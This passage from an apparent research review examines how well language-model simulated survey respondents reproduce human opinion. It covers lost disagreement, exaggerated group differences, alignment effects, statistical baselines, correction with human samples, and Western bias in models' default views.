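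The models in those two studies are several generations old, but the warning still holds. Smith (2026) reports in the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents make some opinions look nearly universal and exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. These two errors can partly hide each other.

### How averages can be right when disagreement is missing

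Suppose a city asks 100 town residents and 100 country residents about a new road toll. Most town residents support it and most country residents oppose it, but a large minority in each group disagrees. A model then simulates the survey and gives every simulated resident the majority view of their group.

| | Town residents in favour | Country residents in favour | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
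| People | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Simulated respondents | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |

The simulated survey has exactly the right total and variance (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both rows), so the variance ratio is 1. But it leaves out the 80 people who disagree with most of their neighbours, and it widens the gap between town and country from 20 points to 100.

The error is visible only after splitting the variance into a part between groups and a part within them. Among the real residents, each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The within-group variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Where people live explains 4% of the variance in the real residents' answers, but all of the variance in the simulated ones.

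The total spread of answers on a rating scale can also shrink. If a model gave each simulated respondent their group's average rating, every group average would be correct, but all the disagreement within groups would be lost.

### 14,000 Europeans and their simulated counterparts

Suchecki and Florès measured the two parts separately. They took 500 European Social Survey respondents from each of 28 countries and gave 31 facts about each person to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The facts were the person's country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and the 21 values. The models then answered 15 questions that the person had answered, on topics such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest current ones. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the critical findings don't obviously serve his commercial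 interests.

For each question, Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 facts. They did this in the same way for the people and for each model. The variation that the persona explains is

R² × (variance of simulated answers) / (variance of human answers)

where R² is the share of variance that the regression predicts among respondents it was not fitted to. On this scale, 1 is all the variation among real people. The figures compare variances rather than standard deviations, and they are averages over the 15 questions.

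| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance it does not explain | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Share of the most common answer | 30% | 47% | 46% |
| Effective dimensions of opinion | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The 31 facts explain only 19% of the variation among people. The other 81% comes from everything the facts leave out, including personal history, passing moods and errors in the survey. Gemini kept 32% of this unexplained variation (0.255 / 0.808) and GPT-5-mini kept 18%. Total variance alone would hide much of Gemini's loss, because its standard deviation was roughly 93% as large as the human one. As with the road toll, too much of that spread came from differences in the 31 facts.

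Suchecki and Florès use the term "over-determination" to mean that the persona determines the simulated answer far more than the same facts determine a real person's answer. Errors in the human data can't plausibly explain this difference. Careless answers are harder to predict, but noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to account for the whole gap between people and GPT-5-mini.

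The models seem to rely too heavily on whichever fact about a person is closest in meaning to the question. In GPT-5-mini's answers about feeling personally responsible for climate change, how much a person cares about nature accounts for 62% of the variation that the persona explains. Among real people it accounts for 25%, less than country of residence does. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona-driven variation was 1.22 in both models, compared with 0.23 among real people. The models' figure is larger than the total variation among the real respondents.

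Much of this extra variation doesn't follow human patterns. The relationships that Suchecki and Florès report between simulated answers and expected human answers imply that only about half of Gemini's persona-driven variation corresponds to differences between real people with those profiles. For GPT-5-mini, the share is a little over two fifths. The models introduced the rest, although a better regression might show that some of those differences exist among people too.

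When the researchers withheld the three most influential facts for each question, the variation due to persona in GPT-5-mini's answers fell by about half, and the most common answer's share rose from 45% to 55%. Withholding facts did not make the models' answers more hesitant.

An answer that many people give can almost disappear from a simulated survey. One in five of the real European respondents said they were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with one in a thousand simulated ones, so the simulated data would include almost no one for a study of political apathy. "Quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, but only 33% of people's.

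The simulated averages in this example were also not especially accurate. The average simulated answer was typically 0.44 (Gemini) or 0.50 (GPT-5-mini) human standard deviations from the average human answer. In a poll of 1,000 people, the sampling error of an average is about 0.03 standard deviations, so a small, well-run poll would be much more accurate.

### Fewer combinations of opinions

The last row of the table concerns how opinions go together. Suchecki and Florès calculated the effective number of dimensions from the correlations between the 15 questions:

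(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent pattern of answers. For 15 questions, the formula equals 15 / (1 + 14c), where c is the average squared correlation between two different questions. The result ranges from 1, when one answer perfectly predicts all the others, to 15, when no two questions are correlated.

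The human figure of 9.67 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.20 between two questions, compared with 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. People combine opinions in ways that are hard to predict, such as distrusting strangers while welcoming immigrants, and the simulated respondents do this less. A simulated survey could match the human spread of answers on every question and still have too few people with unusual combinations of views, so a political party looking for such voters would find too few.

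### Do repetition or more detail bring the disagreement back?

When the rest of the prompt stays the same, simulated answers to a question can differ only because of the persona or the model's random draws. For a faithful sample, the random draws would have to supply the variation that the persona doesn't explain, which is 0.808 on the scale above.

Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini all 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. The random draws produced a variance of 0.098, or 12% of what was needed. All three answers were identical in 58% of cases. Running a simulated survey several times therefore recovers very little of the missing disagreement.

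The researchers did not repeat the test with Gemini because they had set its temperature to zero. At that setting, Gemini's answers for identical personas could hardly vary, which explains some of its over-determination in the main result. The setting can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5-mini ran at a temperature of 1 and had even less unexplained variation.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o on 100 pairs of a persona and an opinion question, asking for each answer 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the pairs.

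Another idea is to give the model much more information about each person, creating a "digital twin" that imitates that individual's survey answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, compared such twins with their human originals in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The twins were based on people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Suchecki and Florès report that the average correlation between a twin and its human was only about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins were also barely more accurate than simulations based only on demographic details, at 0.748 compared with 0.746.

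In the European study, the correlation between simulated and real individuals was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression fitted to other people's answers reached 0.44 with the same 31 facts. The models therefore made poor use of the information in the personas, and adding more facts would not necessarily fix that. The kind of information may matter more than the amount. Park and colleagues, whom Suchecki and Florès cite, found that simulated people based on two-hour interviews predicted survey answers better than ones based on demographics. But better predictions of individuals would not necessarily restore the right amount of disagreement between them.

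### Is alignment the cause?

Suchecki and Florès do not claim that alignment caused their result. Both of their models were aligned, so they had no base model for comparison. They note that the models' training text, the wording of the prompt and how the models draw conclusions from a persona could also contribute.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, ran an early test of alignment's effects. They used five pairs of small models with seven billion parameters each, and only one model in each pair had been through preference training. In one task, 150 simulated people chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. In a population of distinct individuals, one person's two choices should differ less than the choices of two different people. The researchers used the size of this gap as a score.

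People scored 15.8, far above every model. Preference training lowered the models' scores by a further 0.5, about 3% of the human score. This effect is statistically clear but tiny compared with the gap between the models and people. A second task concerned which animals or politicians resemble each other. From these judgments, the researchers estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each animal or politician. Preference training lowered this probability by 0.08. The human values were 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Models based on Google's Gemma were a partial exception in both tasks.

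The small effect may understate how much alignment as a whole reduces variety. Nearly all the models that Murthy and colleagues call non-aligned had already had some fine-tuning, and the one true base model was excluded because it gave too many invalid answers. The study therefore mostly measures what preference training adds after SFT. In Olmo 3, SFT caused most of the loss of variety, which this kind of comparison would miss.

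*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families with their aligned versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The models gave open-ended answers, as in an interview, and another language model matched each answer to one of four options. To reproduce the human results, 25% to 27% of the base models' answers would have to move to another option, compared with 37% to 46% of the aligned models' answers, even though the aligned models ran at a higher temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

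Even base models are not good simulated respondents. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options, without using any model, gives an error of 27%. The base models did clearly beat this baseline on a second measure that treats "agree" as closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree". The aligned models did about as badly as the baseline or worse.

Grief-Albert and colleagues had base and aligned models imitate six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and people with high incomes. In the base models, the differences between groups were about 70% as large as among real people, while in the aligned models they were about twice as large. The aligned models therefore exaggerated group differences, much as Gemini and GPT-5-mini did with the European personas. This is the best evidence so far that post-training contributes to over-determination, but it comes from only three pairs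 of fairly small models. The base and aligned versions also needed different prompts, which could explain part of the gap between them.

Jang and colleagues tested how well models draw at random when no opinions are involved. They told models to produce answers in stated proportions, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%, and compared 200 answers with the target. For OLMo 2, the average error rose at every stage of training, from 24% in the base model to 32% after SFT, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning. When they added SFT's changes to the model's weights a quarter at a time, the error rose with the size of the change. Extensive further training on code did not make another base model, Qwen2.5, worse at the task. The problem therefore seems to be training to follow instructions rather than additional training in general. The base models also failed on some targets, so post-training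 worsened an existing weakness.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* complicates the claim that refusal training narrows simulated answers. The study used three models to imitate respondents to a 2024 Taiwanese election survey, then removed the models' refusal training. The method, called abliteration, finds and disables a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing requests. If the claim were right, removing the training should have increased the spread of answers in all three models.

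| Model | Variance ratio before | Variance ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Removing refusals increased the spread of answers, measured as a ratio of standard deviations, in only one of the models. None became more accurate overall, and gpt-oss lost 6 percentage points of accuracy. This is good evidence against the idea that refusals are the main reason for narrow answers. Other parts of post-training could still be responsible, because the models had also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training.

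### Predicting an answer or drawing a respondent

The prediction task itself is a second complication in the Taiwanese study. The researchers gave the models each person's answers to 28 questions and asked them to predict the answers to 14 others. They also trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on other people's answers to the same survey. The random forest has no post-training, yet its variance ratio was 0.72, within the models' range of 0.67 to 0.85.

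We should expect any method that predicts the most likely answer to lose some disagreement. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile agree with a statement and 40% disagree. Predicting "agree" for all of them is right 60% of the time but removes all the disagreement. Drawing answers at random in the true proportions keeps the disagreement but matches the individual only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Researchers who choose the method that predicts individual answers most accurately will therefore tend to get too little variety.

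The Taiwanese results only partly fit this pattern. The random forest was right 58% of the time. Qwen3.5 (52%) and gpt-oss (51%) were less accurate, and their answers had more spread. But Gemma 3 was less accurate (48%) and had less spread than the random forest, so lower accuracy doesn't always come with more spread. The prompts included the real distribution of answers to each question, which probably helped the models produce a realistic spread.

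The study concludes that language models preserve diversity better than the random forest. They do preserve more of the total spread, but the road toll example shows why that may not be the spread that matters. A trained random forest always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so all of its variance comes from differences between profiles, yet it would still get a ratio of 0.72. The ratio therefore can't show whether the language models were any better at reproducing disagreement among similar people.

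The comparison explains how a simulated survey can fail even when the model's knowledge is sound. A survey needs answers from a range of possible respondents, but an aligned model tends to give its best guess each time. With a random forest, a researcher can sample answers from the estimated probabilities. Sampling from an aligned model's own probabilities helps much less, because they are often concentrated on one option. In tests by Jang and colleagues, the most likely answer was sometimes so far ahead that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, when the highest available setting was 2.

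Such a model can often still describe the distribution of answers. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without any personas, to estimate the percentage of Americans who would choose each answer to 100 opinion questions. The error was 22%, compared with 46% when they pooled the answers of 100 simulated respondents per question. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that aligned models were usually somewhat better than base models at such estimates, the reverse of their result for simulated individuals. Post-training can therefore leave a model's knowledge of public disagreement largely intact while making it worse at simulating the individuals who disagree. Estimated totals are enough for some purposes, and researchers can check or correct them with human data, but studying how one person's opinions fit together requires individual respondents.

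## When can simulated survey answers be used, and how are they corrected?

Simulated answers can help a researcher choose survey questions or guess which of several messages will work best, because these tasks depend on averages. Simulated answers are a poor guide to how many people hold a minority view, how polarised a population is, or how one person's opinions relate to each other. When real answers to the same questions exist, simple statistical methods usually match or beat language models. A small human sample can remove a model's bias, but nearly all the information in the corrected estimate then comes from the human answers.

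### Choosing questions and predicting experiments

Researchers often draft more survey questions than they have room for. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated respondents could help them choose which to include. GPT-4.1 imitated 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, using each person's profile and answers to 258 questions. It then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The team registered its predictions before 1,161 residents answered the real survey, so the model could not have seen the results in training.

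The simulated averages put the questions in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). Two statistical methods based on the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19. The model also predicted quite well which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88) and Black from White residents (0.68).

The model was much worse at ranking questions by the variance of their answers (0.31). Researchers need this ranking if they want to drop questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. Two random halves of the human sample agreed on the ranking at 0.92, so noise in the human data can't explain the failure. The low temperature of 0.3 may have contributed. The model also failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08), but this result means little because the two sides hardly differed on most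 of these local questions, and even the two human halves agreed only at 0.35.

A simulation can produce a good ranking and still make large errors in its estimates. The model predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, but the real figure was 37.5%. A researcher could reasonably use such a simulation to decide which questions to test first on people, but not to report its estimates as results.

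Survey experiments also depend mainly on averages, because they compare the answers of people who saw different messages. If a model's answers are too positive by the same amount in both groups, the error cancels out. For the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants of 70 American experiments. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and reports accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were not public when the model's training data ended.

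However, the simulated effects were systematically too large. A health agency could use them to choose which two of ten messages to test, but not to estimate how many people a message would persuade. Accuracy also depends on the topic. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were harder to predict.

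### How many people is a model's estimate worth?

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as a number of real respondents. They asked 16 models to state what percentage of a population would choose each answer, in most cases without simulating individuals. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people:

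r = V / G

G is the model's squared error, added up over the answer options and averaged over questions. V is the same quantity for a single random respondent. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a model misses both shares by 10 percentage points, G is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. V / G is then 24, so the model is as accurate as a random sample of 24 people would be on average.

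On 961 older questions, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as informative as 23 respondents, and the weakest was as informative as 6. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49 respondents. These newer polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better.

Some estimates are much worse than the average suggests. A tenth of the older questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Combining more models barely helps, because they make similar mistakes. All 16 together were only as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents, and when the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right.

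### Where the missing spread matters

A company might simulate a survey to find out which group of customers most wants a product. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested this use with four models on the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, exaggerated the gap between the highest and lowest groups by a median factor of 2.3 in the American survey and 2.5 in the international one. It identified the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% and 72% of cases, respectively.

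Small samples probably account for part of this. Each question had only about 100 simulated respondents, while the human figures came from the full surveys. If 20% of every group held some view, samples of 14 real people from each of seven groups would show an average gap of nearly 30 points between the highest and lowest group by chance alone, so even a perfect simulation would have picked the wrong group fairly often.

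Chance can't explain the most extreme results. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Someone who relied on the simulation would conclude that Americans were deeply polarised about banks. When the models gave probabilities instead of single answers, their totals for the American survey were close to the real ones, so checking only the totals would not have revealed this problem.

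Models estimate a group's survey answers much more accurately when the prompt includes the real result for the whole population. The model then has to estimate only how the group differs from that result. In weekly American polls, the strongest model Bang and colleagues tested was as accurate as a survey of 27 group members without the overall result and 163 with it.

### What should a simulation be able to beat?

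Knowing that a model predicts 59% of answers correctly means little without a comparison. Three simple methods provide one, and all three need real answers to the same questions.

- **Other respondents' answer frequencies.** If 60% of other people agree with a statement, the method gives everyone a 60% chance of agreeing. It uses no information about the individual.
- **A regression on the same profile.** It learns from other people's answers how age, education and other details relate to opinions, then predicts from the details that the language model also sees.
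- **A Gaussian copula.** This method generates artificial respondents. A program counts how often people chose each answer and estimates the correlation between every pair of questions. It then draws correlated numbers from bell curves, one per question, and converts them into answers. If 30% of people disagree with a statement, the lowest 30% of draws become "disagree". The result reproduces the frequencies and approximately the pairwise correlations, but no more complicated patterns.

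The table compares the best language model in each test with a simple method.

| Test | Best language model | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an American's answers | 58.9% correct | 62.2% (regression) |
| Predicting answers in 63 countries | 27.7% correct | 38.8% (frequencies in similar groups) |
| Resembling a Lithuanian work survey (higher is better) | 0.813 | 0.824 (copula) |
| Covering real American respondents (1 is ideal, higher is worse) | 1.20 | 1.04 (copula) |
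| Ranking new Baltimore questions by average | 0.71 | 0.22 (2025 answers) |

The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues. The third comes from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026). *Probable but Not Valid* compared 47 chat models with 263 Lithuanian employees on 68 questions about their work, using a score that combines answer frequencies, correlations and other survey properties. The difference in score between the best model and a copula fitted to other employees was well within the noise.

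The models did much worse at predicting individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 chat models answer about 20 times for each of some 30 employees, and treated the repeated answers as a forecast. These forecasts were 41% to 104% worse than forecasts based on how often other respondents chose each answer. The models were too certain. A typical model effectively used about 1.4 options per question for one person, compared with 3.9 for the frequencies. The regression improved on the frequencies by only 1.0%, which means that the profiles contained little information about people's answers.

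In 8 of 10 product lines, the latest model resembled the human survey less than an earlier one did, and in 5 of them the drop exceeded the noise. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that post-training may increasingly favour moderate answers, but they did not test this.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) matched each real respondent to two American surveys with the simulated respondent whose answers to 100 questions were most similar. They then divided the distances for the worst-matched respondents by the distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated group covers real people as well as another human sample would, and higher ratios mean worse coverage. On the World Values Survey, six language models scored 1.20 to 1.28 in the main tests. Drawing every answer independently from the human frequencies, which ignores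 connections between opinions, gave 1.16. Stronger models and longer prompts sometimes matched or beat these independent draws, but they never matched the copula, a statistical model that includes those connections.

This comparison favours the simple methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and scored them on the same people. A researcher who already has good answers to a question has little need to simulate them. For a new question, nobody has the data the three methods require, and the Baltimore result shows that a language model can be more useful than older survey data in that case.

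### Correcting an average with a human sample

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which combines many model predictions with a small number of human answers. Researchers could use it to estimate, for example, how many people in a large group would say yes to a question.

1. A model answers for everyone in the group, and 70% of the simulated answers are yes.
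2. The researchers ask 200 members of the group, chosen at random. Of these, 55% say yes.
3. Among the simulated answers for the same 200 people, 68% are yes. The model is therefore 13 points too high.
4. The researchers apply this correction to the whole group: 70% − 13 points = 57%.

The same calculation can start from the human answers: 55% + (70% − 68%) = 57%. The model's answers add only 2 points. They suggest that the 200 people were slightly less likely to say yes than the whole group, so the method adjusts the estimate upward.

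Whether the adjustment helps depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real answers across individuals. Researchers can multiply the 2 points by a weight λ:

corrected share = 55% + λ × (70% − 68%)

With the best possible weight and a very large number of simulated answers, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value for the human sample alone. The n human answers are then worth n / (1 − ρ²). In the European study of simulated respondents, the better model's correlation with real individuals was 0.28, so 200 human answers would be worth

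200 / (1 − 0.28²) = 200 / 0.922 ≈ 217.

In this example, the best weight for the simulated answers is about 0.3, which gives a corrected share of 55.6% instead of 57% and reduces the margin of error from about 6.9 to 6.6 points. Full weight would make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone, equivalent to only about 148 human answers, because a weakly correlated model adds more noise than information. With the regression from the same study, which has a correlation of 0.44, the estimate would be as precise as one from 248 human answers. Doubling the effective sample size would take a correlation of about 0.71.

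van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when such estimators improve the precision of experiments and provide software for dividing a budget between human answers and predictions.

The method can also correct a minority share, since a share is an average. But if the model rarely gives the minority answer, the simulated answers add almost nothing to the human data. Political apathy, for example, was almost absent among the simulated Europeans, so both simulated shares in the formula would be close to zero and the corrected figure would be almost the same as the human one. The correction also leaves the simulated respondents unchanged, so researchers still can't study them as individuals.

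Bang and colleagues instead combine the two sources by treating the model's estimate as r extra respondents. If r is 23, 200 people plus the model would on average be as accurate as 223 people, a gain similar to the one above. However, this method doesn't remove the model's bias on a particular question. In the example, it would give (200 × 55% + 23 × 70%) / 223, or 56.5%, even though the 200 matched answers show that the model's estimate is far too high.

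### Asking more people where the model is worst

A random sample of 200 may include very few members of a small group, so the correction for that group will be imprecise. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, address this by collecting a larger share of the human ratings from groups whose ratings the model predicts poorly. They estimated how different groups would rate the politeness or offensiveness of texts.

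The researchers first collect some human ratings at random. They use these to train a second, simpler model to predict the language model's error from a rater's age, gender and education. They then sample more ratings where they expect larger errors, and update the predictions after each batch. In the final estimate, they weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the extra ratings from one group don't distort the result.

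With GPT-5.2, people aged 50 and over were the hardest group to predict. On politeness, the new method collected an average of 12.2 ratings from them, compared with 9.2 under ordinary sampling, and the average error for this group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points. On offensiveness, it fell only from 5.6 to 5.2 points. However, the average error over all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points on politeness and from 3.9 to 6.0 on offensiveness.

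This trade-off can be worthwhile when the aim is to avoid very poor estimates for one group. But the method finds groups by their demographics, so it would not direct more effort to people with a minority opinion who are spread evenly across ages, genders and levels of education.

### Can personas include the missing differences?

A researcher who needs individual respondents could try to vary the personas more. But simply making the answers more random also makes them less consistent, and real people mostly give the same answer when asked again. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated answers with a survey that asked Americans the same 14 political questions twice, ten days apart. Higher temperatures, life stories and instructions to be diverse made the personas' opinions less rigidly connected, but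 with Qwen3.8-27B, they were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people's.

Their alternative gives each persona lasting differences that a demographic profile leaves out. A program randomly assigns a level of political engagement, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and positions on issues relative to people with similar politics. One strong Democrat might be somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate policy and noticeably more liberal on banks. Personas with little interest in politics are given more of these differences from their party, because research has found that less engaged people follow party lines less closely.

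The researchers then sharpen each persona's answer probabilities so that it answers consistently. The random traits still add variety between personas. Finally, the researchers adjust the answers to match real results for the population and for each party.

On Qwen, these personas reached 95% of human consistency. Their error in the correlations between questions was 1.68, compared with 2.24 to 2.54 for ordinary personas sharpened to a similar consistency and 1.10 between two samples of real people. The new personas changed sides on an issue in 7.4% of cases, close to the 8.1% for real people. Across two models and three surveys, they had the lowest correlation error whenever Bang and colleagues compared methods at equal consistency.

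The result was mixed for the closed model GPT-6.1 Sol, where a simple instruction to be diverse did better once the researchers had matched the answers to each party's results. The method also needs those real results, so it can't be used to find out how many people hold a view. Because a program draws the individual traits at random, the personas can disagree a realistic amount without matching real combinations of background and opinion.

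### When human respondents use chatbots

All these comparisons and corrections assume that people wrote the human answers. The ten-day survey, published in 2018 before modern chatbots, used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. A survey on the same platform might now give very different results because workers could use chatbots to answer.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded copying and pasting, and asked participants whether they had used AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates, since nobody could confirm who had used a chatbot.

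The flagged participants' written answers were more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for the rest. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, and six of them chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist. But 41 of the 46 came from Mechanical Turk, where many participants had closely related internet addresses, so differences between the platforms could explain part of the similarity.

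When survey respondents use chatbots to answer, the human data becomes less varied, which can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. Suppose 10% of people hold a view that chatbots never express. The survey will show 9.2% if 8% of respondents use a chatbot, but only 1.6% if 83.7% do. Prediction-powered inference would then correct the model's estimate towards the wrong figure.

The effect on multiple-choice questions is less clear. Flagged participants did worse on a simple comprehension question (67% correct versus 91%), although current chatbots answered it easily. Some may have used a chatbot only for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly, which would add noise instead of narrowing the results.

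Preventing chatbot use doesn't guarantee good answers either. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they suspected chatbot use in at least 27.5% of cases, and 29.4% of responses were low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On Prolific, they flagged 4 of 50 participants when they made no request about AI and none when they asked participants not to use it, but this difference could be due to chance.

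## Whose views appear when no viewpoint is asked for, and whose should?

When a prompt asks for no particular viewpoint, aligned models' answers to survey questions tend to resemble Western opinion, and they often vary little from one request to the next. Fixing one of these faults can leave the other in place. No single default suits every user, because a reader who wants to understand a debate and a researcher who wants a sample of opinion need different answers.

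### Bias and narrowness

Suppose a city asks its residents whether it should spend more, the same or less on parks. The table compares their answers with those of three imaginary models, each asked the question many times.

| | More | Same | Less | "More" minus "less" | Effective number of views | Match with residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 points | 2.59 | 1 |
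| Biased model | 60% | 20% | 20% | +40 points | 2.59 | 0.8 |
| Narrow model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 points | 1 | 0.8 |
| Biased and narrow model | 100% | 0% | 0% | +100 points | 1 | 0.5 |

The biased model's answers are as varied as the residents', but they overstate support for more spending. The narrow model's answers lean neither way, but 40% of residents hold a view that never appears in them.

The last column is a score that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use to compare two sets of answers:

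match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options. W is the smallest total movement that turns one set of answers into the other, where moving a share of the answers by two steps on the scale counts twice as much as moving it by one. To match the residents, 20% of the narrow model's answers would have to move one step up and 20% one step down, so W is 0.4 and the match is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. For the biased model, 40% of the answers would have to move by one step, which also gives 0.8, so a single similarity score doesn't show which fault a model has.

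They are also harder to separate when a question has no middle option. A model that always answers yes to a yes-or-no question favors one side of that question, but it may have no overall lean if its answers match different groups' views on different questions.

### Which groups do the answers resemble?

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from Pew polls. The table shows how well OpenAI's base model davinci and its aligned model text-davinci-003 matched five groups of Americans when the prompt named no group.

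| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The aligned model matched every group less well, which suggests narrowness. The match also fell about twice as much for very conservative people as for very liberal ones, which suggests bias. (The two models may differ in more than post-training.)

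Further analysis supported both explanations. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option a probability above 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues exaggerated each political group's most common answers, the model resembled the resulting caricatures of liberals and moderates. For example, its answers expressed approval of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. On topics such as religion, however, the model was closer to conservatives.

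The people who rated answers for OpenAI may have influenced this lean. They were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues could not confirm the link because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) found a pattern closer to a pure narrowing of answers than to a shift towards American opinion. They measured how far models' answers to international survey questions were from real national results, where a distance of 0 means an exact match. Between the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 13B, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the United States, from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japan and from 0.39 to 0.55 for Germany. These rises are about the same, but the American one should have been smaller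 if post-training had mainly moved the model towards American opinion.

All these models are now obsolete, but newer ones still lean towards the West. For *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. One consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. On these, the models' answers were much more similar to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. The average gap in cosine similarity was about 0.30, and only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Haslett and colleagues averaged 20 answers to each question, so this result measures bias but not how much the answers varied.

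The other questionnaire, on moral priorities such as loyalty and equality, is a weaker test because even the average Chinese response was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. However, the gap was clearly larger for all 20 models. China's government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values. These results don't show that the rule has failed, because most of the questions concerned personal morality.

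A prompt's language can also change a model's default views, but not necessarily towards those of people who speak that language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that models' political neutral point shifts across 16 languages. Grouping the languages by these shifts matched a well-known division of the world into civilisations little better than chance, with a median agreement of 0.03 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groups.

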